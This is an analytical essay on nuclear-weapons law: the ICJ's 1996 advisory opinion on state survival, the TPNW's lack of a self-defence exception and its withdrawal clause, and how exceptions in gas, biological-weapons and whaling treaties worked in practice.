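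The other four dissenters did not share this view. Vice-President Stephen Schwebel thought state practice showed that threatening or using nuclear weapons could be lawful in some circumstances. He cited the Gulf War, when a threat that Iraq understood as nuclear may have deterred it from using chemical and biological weapons. In the United Nations summary he calls that threat "not only eminently lawful but intensely desirable". But he denied that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons on a scale that would kill many millions indiscriminately. Judge Gilbert Guillaume voted against the paragraph because the Court had not expressly recognized a right to use nuclear weapons as the ultimate means of survival. Judge Shigeru Oda thought the Court should never have answered the Assembly's request because he considered it a political attempt to promote disarmament, and he believed the equivocal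 result proved his point.

Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected mainly to the Court's reasoning. She thought the Court had listed the rules of humanitarian law without applying them. She also found the word "generally" unclear, since it might refer to the number of cases, to certain types of nuclear weapon or to exceptions that the Court had not described. Unlike Koroma and Weeramantry, she did not think the existing rules made every nuclear weapon illegal.

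The judges who voted for the paragraph also disagreed with each other. Fleischhauer accepted a last-resort right, while Judge Raymond Ranjeva stressed that the laws of war apply equally to victims and aggressors. Ranjeva thought this explained why the Court had not upheld an exception for extreme self-defence, and he hoped that no court would ever have to decide such a case. Judge Shi Jiuyong objected to giving deterrence any weight in determining the law, because he considered it a policy of some powerful states and their allies that had no legal value.

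### Fleischhauer's right and Bedjaoui's warning

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (1996), Fleischhauer made the most developed case for an exception. He described the Court's conclusions as incomplete and vague, and attributed this to the "terrible dilemma" facing anyone who considers the question. Humanitarian law seems to exclude nuclear weapons almost entirely, yet a complete exclusion would severely restrict self-defence for a state facing destruction. He considered humanitarian law and the right of self-defence equal in rank, so he thought neither should simply override the other.

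His solution was to look for their smallest common denominator. A state could use nuclear weapons as a last resort if it was attacked with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or in some other way that threatened its existence. The usual conditions of self-defence, including proportionality, would still apply. The United Nations summary describes the resulting margin for lawful use as "extremely narrow". An ally could also use nuclear weapons on the victim's behalf, as collective self-defence.

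Bedjaoui voted for the same paragraph but feared that people would read it as permission. In his declaration he called nuclear weapons "the ultimate evil" and said that the Court had only recorded an uncertainty in the law. He thought it would be rash to rank one state's survival without hesitation above that of humanity. He added that self-defence could not release a state from the basic norms of humanitarian law, even when its survival was at stake.

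Bedjaoui's warning is convincing if a nuclear strike risks a general nuclear war. Fleischhauer could reply that a limited strike on an invading army might not endanger humanity. But the defending state would have to predict how other nuclear powers would react, and people outside both countries would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. Fleischhauer's conditions deal mainly with the danger to the defending state and the proportionality of its response. They would not protect everyone else unless the assessment of proportionality included the risk of escalation.

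### An exception, a gap or a refusal to answer

Guillaume thought that the Court had recognized an exception by implication. He argued that if the law gives states no guidance in the extreme case, they remain free to act as they think fit. His argument depends on a principle usually drawn from the 1927 *Lotus* case, that a state may do whatever international law does not expressly prohibit. Reinicke's *The Nuclear Question* reports that Bedjaoui rejected this use of *Lotus*. Bedjaoui wrote that the earlier court had given states a green light, whereas the 1996 Court did not feel able to give a signal "either way". His casting vote carried the paragraph, and he denied that it contained an exception, so it is hard to attribute one to the Court.

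Others think the Court found a gap in the law. Lawyers call it a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", when a court declines to decide because the law provides no answer. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended this result, arguing that a court giving advice must state the law as it finds it and cannot fill gaps or improve the law where states have left it inconclusive. Higgins agreed that the Court had declared a *non liquet* but thought it should not have, because self-defence is one of the most developed areas of international law. Shahabuddeen and Koroma also thought the existing law was enough for an answer.

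A third possibility is that the Court lacked facts. Nobody had shown the judges whether a small nuclear weapon could destroy a military target without excessive harm to civilians. That would explain the doubt in paragraph 95, but it doesn't explain the Court's emphasis on survival. Whether a warhead would kill civilians depends on the weapon and its target, not on the danger facing the state that fires it. The Court also based its conclusion on "the current state of international law", so its uncertainty was at least partly legal.

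The harshest reading is that the Court avoided the question. Schwebel said that on the most important issue about force in the modern age, the Court had found that it had no opinion. Reinicke, more sympathetically, argues that if the Court had declared every nuclear threat illegal, nuclear-armed states that respected the law would have struggled to deter those that did not. He thinks the nuclear powers would have ignored such a ruling, damaging the Court's authority, and that the judges therefore left the matter to disarmament negotiations. Reinicke is inferring the judges' motives, but the opinion gives him some support. The Court cited deterrence just before declining to decide, and it held unanimously that states must pursue and complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament.

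The opinion is probably best understood as a *non liquet* that resulted partly from the Court's reluctance to rule on deterrence. It establishes neither a last-resort exception nor a complete ban. A government that cites it as permission is relying on Guillaume's inference rather than on anything the Court decided. The uncertainty may worry a country trying to predict what a desperate neighbour will do almost as much as a written exception would.

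### Whether self-defence can excuse a breach of the laws of war

Higgins objected that the second sentence of paragraph 105(2)E left open whether a use of nuclear weapons that violated humanitarian law might still be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. If a state under attack fired a nuclear weapon at enemy warships far out at sea, and the strike was necessary and proportionate and complied with all the rules protecting civilians and combatants, it would be lawful under the Court's own reasoning. The Court's uncertainty must therefore have concerned uses that violate humanitarian law. Higgins pointed out that even the nuclear powers had not claimed that such uses could be lawful.

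If survival could excuse such a violation, it's hard to see why the excuse should be limited to nuclear weapons. The ICRC casebook asks students whether a state in the same danger could torture prisoners of war, execute the wounded or carry weapons in ambulances marked with the red cross. The enemy might make the same claim, especially if the war had turned against it. Each side could then argue that the rules no longer applied to it, in the wars where people most need them.

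Most of the opinion weighs against an exception for the survival of a state. In paragraph 105(2)D the Court held unanimously that any threat or use of nuclear weapons should comply with the laws of war. It also called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible". The sentence on state survival is a weak basis for setting those rules aside, because it is ambiguous and was adopted on a casting vote.

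Survival may still matter when a state applies the laws of war, because some of those rules weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. Higgins thought that only an extraordinary advantage could outweigh the civilian casualties of a nuclear strike. It would have to concern the survival of the state or the prevention of vast suffering among its own people, and the state must have no other way to destroy the target. She still considered deliberate attacks on civilians absolutely prohibited.

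This gives survival a role without making it a general excuse. If no treaty banned the weapon, the invaded state might lawfully use it against an army in open country, but it could not destroy an enemy city to force a surrender. Walzer's moral exemption is broader because it can permit attacks on civilians. The legal position is closer to Wheatley's argument about rules that leave room for judgment.

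### Paragraph 39 and weapons that a treaty bans

The International Court of Justice dealt separately with weapons that a treaty or custom already makes "unlawful *per se*", or in itself. It stated in paragraph 39 of its opinion that such a weapon does not become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose under the UN Charter. Self-defence is such a purpose, so a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot justify using nerve gas by showing that it was invaded.

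The same reasoning applies to the parties to a nuclear ban. In 1996 the Court could discuss a possible last-resort use only because it had found no comprehensive prohibition. The TPNW now comprehensively prohibits nuclear weapons for the states that have joined it, and it has no equivalent of the Court's second sentence. A party to the treaty therefore cannot rely on the doubt in paragraph 105(2)E, while a nuclear-armed state that has not joined can still try to. If such a state invades a party, the invaded state has less legal freedom than the invader. This result is uncomfortable, but it is a normal consequence of a treaty that binds only its parties.

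The Court's treatment of environmental treaties helps explain the difference. It asked whether states had meant those treaties to impose "obligations of total restraint" during war, and found that they had not. A treaty whose parties promise never to use a weapon under any circumstances does impose such obligations. Fleischhauer's argument is also harder to make against such a treaty, because he was trying to reconcile two general principles of equal rank, whereas a party to a ban has also made a specific promise about the weapon.

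Guillaume's view is the main objection to this conclusion. According to the United Nations summary, he held that no treaty or customary rule can detract from the natural right of self-defence. If he is right, even an express ban might not bind a state that has no other means of survival. But states regularly give up weapons that might be useful in a future war, and his view is hard to reconcile with paragraph 39, in which the Court makes no exception for extreme danger.

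Some nuclear powers also seem not to take Guillaume's view for granted. Several regional treaties create zones free of nuclear weapons, with protocols in which nuclear powers promise not to threaten the zone's members with such weapons. *'All Options Are on the Table'* (Hood and Cormier, 2026) reports that France ratified four of these protocols while declaring that its promise did not impair its right of self-defence. If self-defence automatically overrode such promises, France would not have needed to say so. This is only modest evidence, since governments often add such statements out of caution.

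Paragraph 39 establishes only that a legitimate purpose doesn't make an illegal weapon lawful. It doesn't settle whether a state that breaks the treaty can later plead necessity. It also doesn't directly address developing a weapon in peacetime, before any armed attack has given the state a right of self-defence.

### Threats and "vital interests"

The Court held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. This matters because nuclear-armed states have relied on threats far more often than on use. Hood and Cormier, who teach international law in New Zealand and Australia, explain that a nuclear threat violates the Charter if a state explicitly or implicitly promises to use the weapons, communicates that promise to a specific target and is credible. But the threat is lawful if the state would carry it out only in necessary and proportionate self-defence.

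Hood and Cormier think most deterrence policies are probably lawful on this test, because governments address them to the world at large. The policies differ in what would trigger a nuclear response. Hood and Cormier say China's covers only nuclear attacks, while Britain's also covers chemical and biological attacks. They say Russia's includes conventional attacks that Russia cannot answer with conventional weapons, and France's includes any attack on its "vital interests".

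The phrase "vital security interests" is much broader than the Court's condition that a state's survival be at stake, because a country can lose something it regards as vital, such as a shipping route or a border province, and continue to exist. In 1996 Shahabuddeen noted that the nuclear powers used the phrase flexibly, but he thought their general position still came down to survival. This seems a generous reading. Burroughs (2024), in *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats*, considers references to vital interests vague, although he thinks a stated readiness to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is specific enough to count as a threat.

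Governments have also made nuclear threats when their survival was not obviously in danger. On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who directly attacked Russia would face "ominous consequences". Hood and Cormier think this was an illegal threat against NATO countries, because it covered any direct attack and most attacks would not make a nuclear response necessary. That September, in a speech celebrating the "liberation" of four Ukrainian regions, he promised to use all available weapons if Russia's "territorial integrity" was threatened. A government that claims its neighbour's land can describe the neighbour's defence of that land as a threat to its own territory.

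The United States has also made questionable threats. After a North Korean nuclear test in 2016, it flew a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber over South Korea and said it was responding to North Korea's provocation. Hood and Cormier consider this an illegal threat. The test was alarming, but it was neither an armed attack on South Korea nor evidence that one was imminent, so self-defence could not justify the threat, even on behalf of an ally.

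Threats made during a war are harder to judge. The Court said that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would violate humanitarian law, but leaders rarely say which weapon or target they mean. Harry Truman said in 1950 that "every weapon we have" was available for the Korean War, and Hood and Cormier cannot tell whether the use he had in mind would have been lawful. They have the same difficulty with Putin's September threat, made during the war in Ukraine. The Norwegian lawyer Gro Nystuen, whom they discuss, thinks the Court's rule had no basis. In her view, humanitarian law prohibits only particular threats, such as a threat to leave no survivors or one made primarily to terrorize civilians.

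Burroughs, an analyst at the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, admits that the Court did not explain where its rule came from. But he finds the alternative implausible, because a specific threat to use biological weapons would then seem lawful, even though using them is not. He points to a 2022 declaration by the G20, a group of major economies that includes several nuclear powers, which called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Burroughs thinks states should now move beyond the Court's uncertainty about cases where a state's survival is at stake.

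Nuclear powers already claimed a right to protect their vital interests before 1996, so that language did not originate with the opinion. Even Guillaume's generous reading would permit nuclear weapons only when a state's survival was at stake, and none of the American or Russian threats described here was limited to that situation. But the Court did not say who decides whether survival is at stake, and a government issuing a threat will usually decide for itself.

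## Why the nuclear ban treaty has no self-defence exception

The World Court had not decided whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The states that negotiated the TPNW in 2017 knew this and chose to prohibit their use even then. The Court had said that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the laws of war, but the treaty's preamble says that "any use" would. The closest thing to an exception in the treaty is a right to withdraw, which delegates argued about two days before they adopted the text.

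### How Articles 1, 16 and 17 fit together

The parties undertake in Article 1 "never under any circumstances" to do any of the forbidden acts. Daniel Rietiker and Manfred Mohr, lawyers who belong to groups campaigning against nuclear weapons, write in their commentary *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* that this covers acts against states outside the treaty, and even rebels or terrorists. They call the Court's sentence on survival an "escape hatch" and say the treaty removes it. Article 16 prevents a state from restoring the exception for itself through a reservation, as states did for poison gas under the Geneva Protocol.

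Under Article 17, the treaty has unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter threaten its "supreme interests". It must describe those events in a notice to the UN Secretary-General. While it remains in the treaty, it may not build or use nuclear weapons, however great the danger.

*Questioning the status of the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons* (Evans, 2021) shows that the two halves of Article 17 come from different groups of treaties. The wording about extraordinary events first appeared in the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and later in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaties banning landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) left out that wording but supplied the other half, the rule that delays the withdrawal of a party at war.

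### The dispute of 5 July 2017

Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican ambassador who presided over the negotiations, released the final draft on 3 July 2017 and planned to adopt it on 7 July. According to Mukhatzhanova (2017), delegations had little more than a day to consult their governments. Many came to the meeting on 5 July expecting to amend the text and were annoyed when she resisted changes.

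A summary of that meeting, the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Decides to Retain* (2017), records several delegations' objections to Article 17. Palestine said the article implied there could be good reasons for leaving, and wanted it to deal only with the treaty's duration. Ghana suggested removing the whole article because the conference was meant to prohibit nuclear weapons, not regulate them. Chile preferred to leave withdrawal to the Vienna Convention but said it would not block agreement. Sweden, by contrast, wanted to delete the sentence that keeps a party at war bound, which it thought impeded states' sovereign rights.

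Ray Acheson, a disarmament campaigner who wanted the clause removed, gives the fullest account of what followed in *And the text goes to translation* (Acheson, 2017). Acheson reports that South Africa joined Palestine in appealing for the clause's deletion and that most states in the debate agreed. When Whyte Gómez acknowledged this and moved to delete the two paragraphs on withdrawal, the room applauded. But Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Iran, the Philippines, Sweden and a few others wanted to keep a withdrawal provision, and she went back to seeking agreement on the existing text.

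Rietiker and Mohr, by contrast, say that the majority preferred the clause as a compromise between arms control and humanitarian treaties, and that only campaigners and certain states opposed it. Neither account includes a count. Both could be partly right, since most delegations may have accepted the compromise when a smaller group worked it out the week before, even if most of those who spoke on 5 July wanted it deleted. Evans also describes the states that insisted on the clause as a small minority.

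Acheson had three objections to the withdrawal clause. First, it relied on an outdated idea of state security, since it's hard to see how acquiring "weapons to commit genocide" would make anyone safer. Second, it was completely subjective, because each state could decide what counted as an extraordinary event or a supreme interest. Third, it contradicted the treaty's humanitarian purpose of prohibiting the weapons for everyone because of what they do to people. A few states replied that a party might want to leave for reasons other than acquiring nuclear weapons, but Acheson could not think of a convincing one.

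Deleting the clause would not have expressly prohibited withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, a party wanting to leave would have had to show that the negotiators had meant to allow it, which would have been difficult after such a debate. Acheson mentions another possible fix, a plain right to withdraw with no reference to supreme interests. That would have made leaving easier, because a party would not have had to claim extraordinary circumstances. The objectors evidently cared about what the wording implied as well as about who might leave.

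The objectors gave way because they wanted a treaty by Friday, 7 July. As Mukhatzhanova explains, delegates recognized that reopening one part of the text could undo agreement on the rest. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance, so the objectors might have forced a vote, but they could have lost the support of the states that wanted the clause. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

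Not all the states that asked for the concession have joined the treaty. In the list of signatures published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in March 2026, Bangladesh and the Philippines are parties, Algeria has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, Iran and Sweden have neither signed nor ratified. Chile, Ghana, Palestine and South Africa, which wanted the clause left out, have all joined.

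### Whether the right to leave is an exception in disguise

Beatrice Fihn, who directed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons during the negotiations, thought Article 17 undid part of Article 1. Evans quotes her as saying that the phrase about supreme interests "feeds the narrative" that there are certain reasons to have nuclear weapons. The British scholar Nick Ritchie argued during the talks that it was incongruous to ban a weapon because its effects are unacceptable and then let a state pursue it after giving notice. An early draft set the notice period at three months, and the negotiators later extended it to twelve.

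The right to leave differs from a last-resort exception mainly in its timing. Moral arguments for an exception depend on a danger that is close and leaves no alternative. Article 17 is nearly useless against such a danger, because withdrawal requires a year's notice and cannot take effect while the state is at war. It works well for a government that expects trouble in five or ten years, which can give notice, wait, and begin its weapons programme without breaching this treaty. Article 17 is therefore more useful to states with speculative fears than to the state with the best moral case for an exception.

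Evans explains that the wartime rule is meant to stop a party from withdrawing so that it can use nuclear weapons in a war as soon as its notice expires. But the rule has some odd effects, because the text doesn't specify how serious "an armed conflict" must be or who must have started it. A government fighting a long insurgency might remain bound for decades. A hostile neighbour that learned of a party's notice could attack in the eleventh month, and the victim would then be bound for as long as the war lasted. That lends some support to Sweden's complaint, although the rule also protects people from a government that wants to leave the treaty while losing a war.

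The extraordinary events a party cites must also relate to the subject matter of the treaty. A neighbour's nuclear test clearly qualifies, but tanks massing on a border arguably do not. This requirement may restrain nobody in practice, since the treaty gives no one else the power to reject a party's explanation.

Leaving the TPNW would not free a state from its other obligations. Nearly all the parties have also promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they would have to leave that treaty too to acquire them legally. Rietiker and Mohr argue that customary law may already forbid the use of nuclear weapons, or may come to forbid it as more states ratify the ban. If so, a state that withdrew would still be forbidden to use them. They regret that the negotiators didn't adopt Palestine's fallback suggestion, a sentence from the Chemical Weapons Convention saying that withdrawal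 doesn't affect a state's other legal obligations.

The parties could still remove the clause. Under Article 10, two-thirds of them can adopt an amendment, which takes effect once a majority have ratified it. However, it binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep the clause could decline to ratify the amendment.

### Why supporters reject an exception for survival

The treaty's supporters did not expect it to disarm anyone soon. Mukhatzhanova describes their aim as delegitimizing nuclear weapons, so that governments find it harder to base military and foreign policy on them. Campaigners usually call this stigma. They hope nuclear weapons will become like poison gas, which respectable governments don't want to be seen owning.

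A survival exception would weaken the ban because nuclear-armed states give survival as their reason for keeping the weapons. If the treaty allowed a state to use or build a nuclear weapon when nothing else could save it, the parties would be agreeing that the weapon can save a state and that this is a legitimate purpose. They could then disagree with France or Pakistan only about whether its circumstances are dangerous enough, and each government would judge that for itself. An exception would also conflict with the treaty's reason for condemning nuclear weapons, which is the harm they do to people and the environment. That harm is just as great when the state that uses them is desperate.

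The same reasoning explains why the treaty forbids threats. Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland thought a separate ban on threats unnecessary, because the UN Charter already prohibits threats of force, and some feared that repeating the rule would weaken it. But Mukhatzhanova reports that other delegations wanted to condemn deterrence, which relies on a standing threat to retaliate, and that they prevailed. Whyte Gómez said after the adoption that the threat of use "lies at the heart of deterrence". A self-defence exception would have undermined that condemnation by accepting deterrence's main premise, that a state may use nuclear weapons to survive.

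This is a good argument against writing an exception into Article 1, but a less convincing one against Article 17. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a withdrawal clause with the same reference to supreme interests, and chemical weapons still carry a strong stigma. By including a right to leave, the parties acknowledge that governments sometimes put their own judgment first, which everyone already knows. Permitting use of the weapon would go further, because the parties would be approving the act.

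### The security objection

When talks on the treaty began, Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, asked whether anyone thought North Korea would ban nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France rejected the treaty on the day it was adopted. In a joint statement that Rietiker and Mohr reproduce, they said that nuclear deterrence had been essential to peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years, and that a ban that ignored the security concerns behind deterrence could not lead to "the elimination of a single nuclear weapon". Low notes in *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* that China and Russia joined them in a 2018 statement that the treaty "ignores the international security context".

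Haley's question points to a real weakness. If every nuclear power except North Korea disarmed, its neighbours would lose the American deterrent, and the treaty would give them nothing to replace it. The negotiators also didn't work out in detail how to verify disarmament. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says they deliberately left this until a nuclear-armed state joins.

A survival exception would not necessarily have helped. The three governments objected to the treaty because it was incompatible with deterrence, which requires weapons that are ready all the time. An exception allowing use only as a last resort would still have required them to give up their arsenals in peacetime. To satisfy them, the exception would have had to permit permanent possession and standing threats to use the weapons, which would have left little of the ban.

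Supporters of the treaty also deny that they ignored security, and Evans collects statements in which they made security arguments. Sweden said in 2016 that one country's claim to security through nuclear weapons "means another country's insecurity". Austria argued in 2017 that every state, including those with nuclear weapons, would be safer if none had them. The treaty's preamble says that a world without nuclear weapons would serve "both national and collective security interests". Rietiker and Mohr add that the nuclear powers promised in the NPT to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and that their failure to do so has damaged the security system more than the new treaty has.

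These replies are stronger about the world as a whole than about any one country. Everyone may well be safer in a world without nuclear weapons, but Estonia may well be less safe next year if its allies give theirs up. The two sides disagree mainly about the transition. Supporters think states will never give up deterrence until the weapons lose their prestige, whereas opponents think the danger has to lessen first.

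For countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, joining the treaty would probably cause more political problems than legal ones. Chatham House says that a NATO member could join and keep taking part in joint military operations, as long as its own tasks had no link to any activity the treaty forbids. It could no longer host nuclear weapons, which five members now do. Its allies would probably see the decision to join as a rejection of NATO's nuclear umbrella, which has great symbolic value for the alliance.

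Some critics dislike both the treaty's ban on reservations and its withdrawal clause. Chatham House also answers them, saying that these provisions essentially follow the NPT. The withdrawal clause does, but the NPT has no article on reservations.

### Whether the taboo restrains anyone

The stigma argument works only if a moral rule can restrain a government that has the weapon and a reason to use it. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald, makes the main historical case that it can, comparing American decisions in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. In 1945 officials hardly debated whether using the bomb was wrong. By 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that the taboo around atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", which suggests that it was already restraining them.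 In 1991 senior officials gave little serious thought to using nuclear weapons.

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain this restraint, because North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But there were practical reasons for it. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, wrote in his memoirs that a staff study found it would take many small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one Iraqi division spread out in the desert. The survival of the United States was also not at stake in any of these wars. Tannenwald's history is therefore evidence that a norm can restrain a powerful state in a war it could survive losing, but not evidence of what the same state would do if its survival were at stake. The history also concerns the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the TPNW is meant to extend the stigma to possession.

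Survey experiments are less encouraging. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when only the conventional strike's chance was cut to 45 percent. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mostly worried that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies.

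In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described to survey respondents a war that Iran had started by attacking an American warship. The United States could march on Tehran and expect to lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent when it would kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

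These respondents were not facing national extinction. Many of them would have used the weapon to save soldiers or improve the odds of an attack, which is far below the threshold Walzer or Fleischhauer had in mind. If the public already weighs the rule against military advantage, an official exception might confirm that way of thinking. But the results also suggest that, at least in the United States, "never under any circumstances" describes what the treaty's supporters hope people will believe more than what people believe now.

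Later work qualifies these findings without overturning them. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found that Americans were not alone in being willing to use nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery revisited the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that answers depended a good deal on how the survey framed the choice, and that most Americans thought it wrong to target civilians. Leaders may also differ from the public. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in a simulation.

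Experiments have measured support for joining the ban treaty. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, for a 2020 article. About 75 percent wanted Japan to join and 18 percent were opposed, and neither policy arguments against joining nor social pressure produced a majority against it. In a later American study, the same researchers found that criticism of the treaty could reduce support for it. None of these experiments compared an absolute ban with one that allowed use for survival, so they do not directly test the claim that an exception would weaken the stigma.

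### Membership and the first Review Conference

The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). By then the treaty had 75 parties, and 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Low counted 66 parties in September 2022, so the treaty had gained only nine in about four years. He also found that 120 to 130 states regularly voted for the treaty in the UN General Assembly, which suggests that several dozen governments support the ban but have not yet bound themselves to it.

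All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI. Forty-six countries attended as observers. The parties declared that immediately ending reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines "is imperative", and they called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control as artificial intelligence enters command and early-warning systems. They also agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land.

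The boycott also affects whether the ban can ever bind states that refuse to join. Low thought in 2022 that the treaty had too few members to establish a general rule against nuclear weapons, especially since no nuclear-armed state had joined. Even if such a rule developed, states that had consistently rejected it might be exempt as "persistent objectors". Chatham House thinks the United States, Britain and France could qualify because of their 2017 statement and their opposition to the treaty since then.

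## What happened to bans with written exceptions

The states that wrote the TPNW refused an exception for a state's survival partly because they expected it to weaken the ban. Other treaties contain exceptions, and governments have used some of them for decades. Reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol let states retaliate with gas if they were attacked with it, and world trade law has an exception for wars and emergencies. The conventions on biological weapons and whaling permit otherwise forbidden activities for purposes such as research. In 1997, the negotiators of the landmine ban refused the United States an exception for Korea, and the United States did not join.

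### Answering gas with gas

The usual reservation to the Geneva Protocol, quoted in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), had two parts. A state accepted duties only toward other parties to the protocol, and it would "cease to be bound" toward any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol* lists the Soviet Union (1928) and Britain (1930) as joining with both conditions. The United States did not join until 1975 and kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

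Each government decided for itself whether an enemy had used gas first, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geneva Protocol* notes that the protocol had no system of verification. A false report during a war could therefore have released a state from the ban. The exception also applied when an enemy's ally used gas, so an attack by one member of a coalition could have exposed all the others to retaliation.

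In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not fight with it. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason, so the exception permitting retaliation may have helped to preserve the ban. The worst violations had little to do with that exception. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although neither victim had used gas first. Italy tried to justify this partly by citing Ethiopian atrocities, none of which involved gas.

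The exception did create a danger, because an army that plans to retaliate with gas has to keep some nearby. In December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship carrying mustard bombs in case Germany used gas first. The mustard injured more than 600 servicemen and sailors, over 80 of whom died, and an unknown number of townspeople. The United States was not yet a party to the protocol, but it followed the same policy of using gas only in retaliation.

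The later conventions on biological and chemical weapons removed the right to retaliate. The Trench explains that the Geneva Protocol worked like a contract, which one side may stop honoring when the other breaks it, whereas each state commits itself separately to the newer treaties. Those treaties also forbid possession, so a party that obeys them has no such weapons to retaliate with. Most parties to the protocol that had reserved the right to retaliate have since withdrawn their reservations.

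Removing the exception did not end violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators concluded that its government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Syria denied the attack. The convention has no exception that Syria could have used to justify one.

### Protective work and the Soviet biological programme

The 1972 convention on biological weapons forbids germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Without those words it would have outlawed much vaccine research. The convention bans bombs and other equipment for spreading disease in war without exception. But each party decides how much anthrax its vaccine research needs, and no inspectors check. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security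 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments that keep the convention's official documents, was expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

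The allowance for protective work did not cause this. No reading of "protective" covers smallpox prepared for missile warheads, and for most of the programme's existence the Soviet government hid it instead of defending it under the treaty. It would very likely have done the same under a ban with no allowance.

The allowance did make the programme easier to hide. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so seeing one did not show a visitor what it was for. When British and American experts toured Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts described the work as defensive. But the lack of any inspections before then was the bigger problem.

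The allowance also causes disputes between governments without secret arsenals. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. American officials called the project defensive, but critics said the convention bans such devices whatever their purpose. A rival government that discovered the project would have struggled to know which description to believe.

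Negotiators of the 1993 chemical convention faced the same difficulty and responded by limiting quantities. A party may make the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, for protective or medical research, but it may never hold more than one tonne of them in total. It must also declare the facilities and admit inspectors. An allowance for protective work can therefore be fairly tight if the drafters limit the quantity and require inspections.

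### Whaling for science

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Killing whales under such a permit is exempt from all the convention's other rules. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty. The commission's scientists review proposals but cannot block them.

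In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. A party that objects in time to such a rule is exempt from it. Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, under American pressure. The following season it began killing whales in the Antarctic under research permits, and the convention allows a permit holder to sell the meat. Japan's permit catches from 1987 to 2019, as listed in the commission's *Total Catches*, add up to 17,637 whales.

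Japan's Antarctic fleet killed 1,941 whales in its last commercial season but only 273 in its first season under permits. The annual catch later peaked at 866. The moratorium therefore had some effect, even though Japan used the exception generously.

Australia sued Japan in 2010 over Japan's second Antarctic whaling programme, JARPA II. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that a government may decide whether to issue a whaling permit and on what conditions, but that whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The Court then asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and use of lethal methods were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

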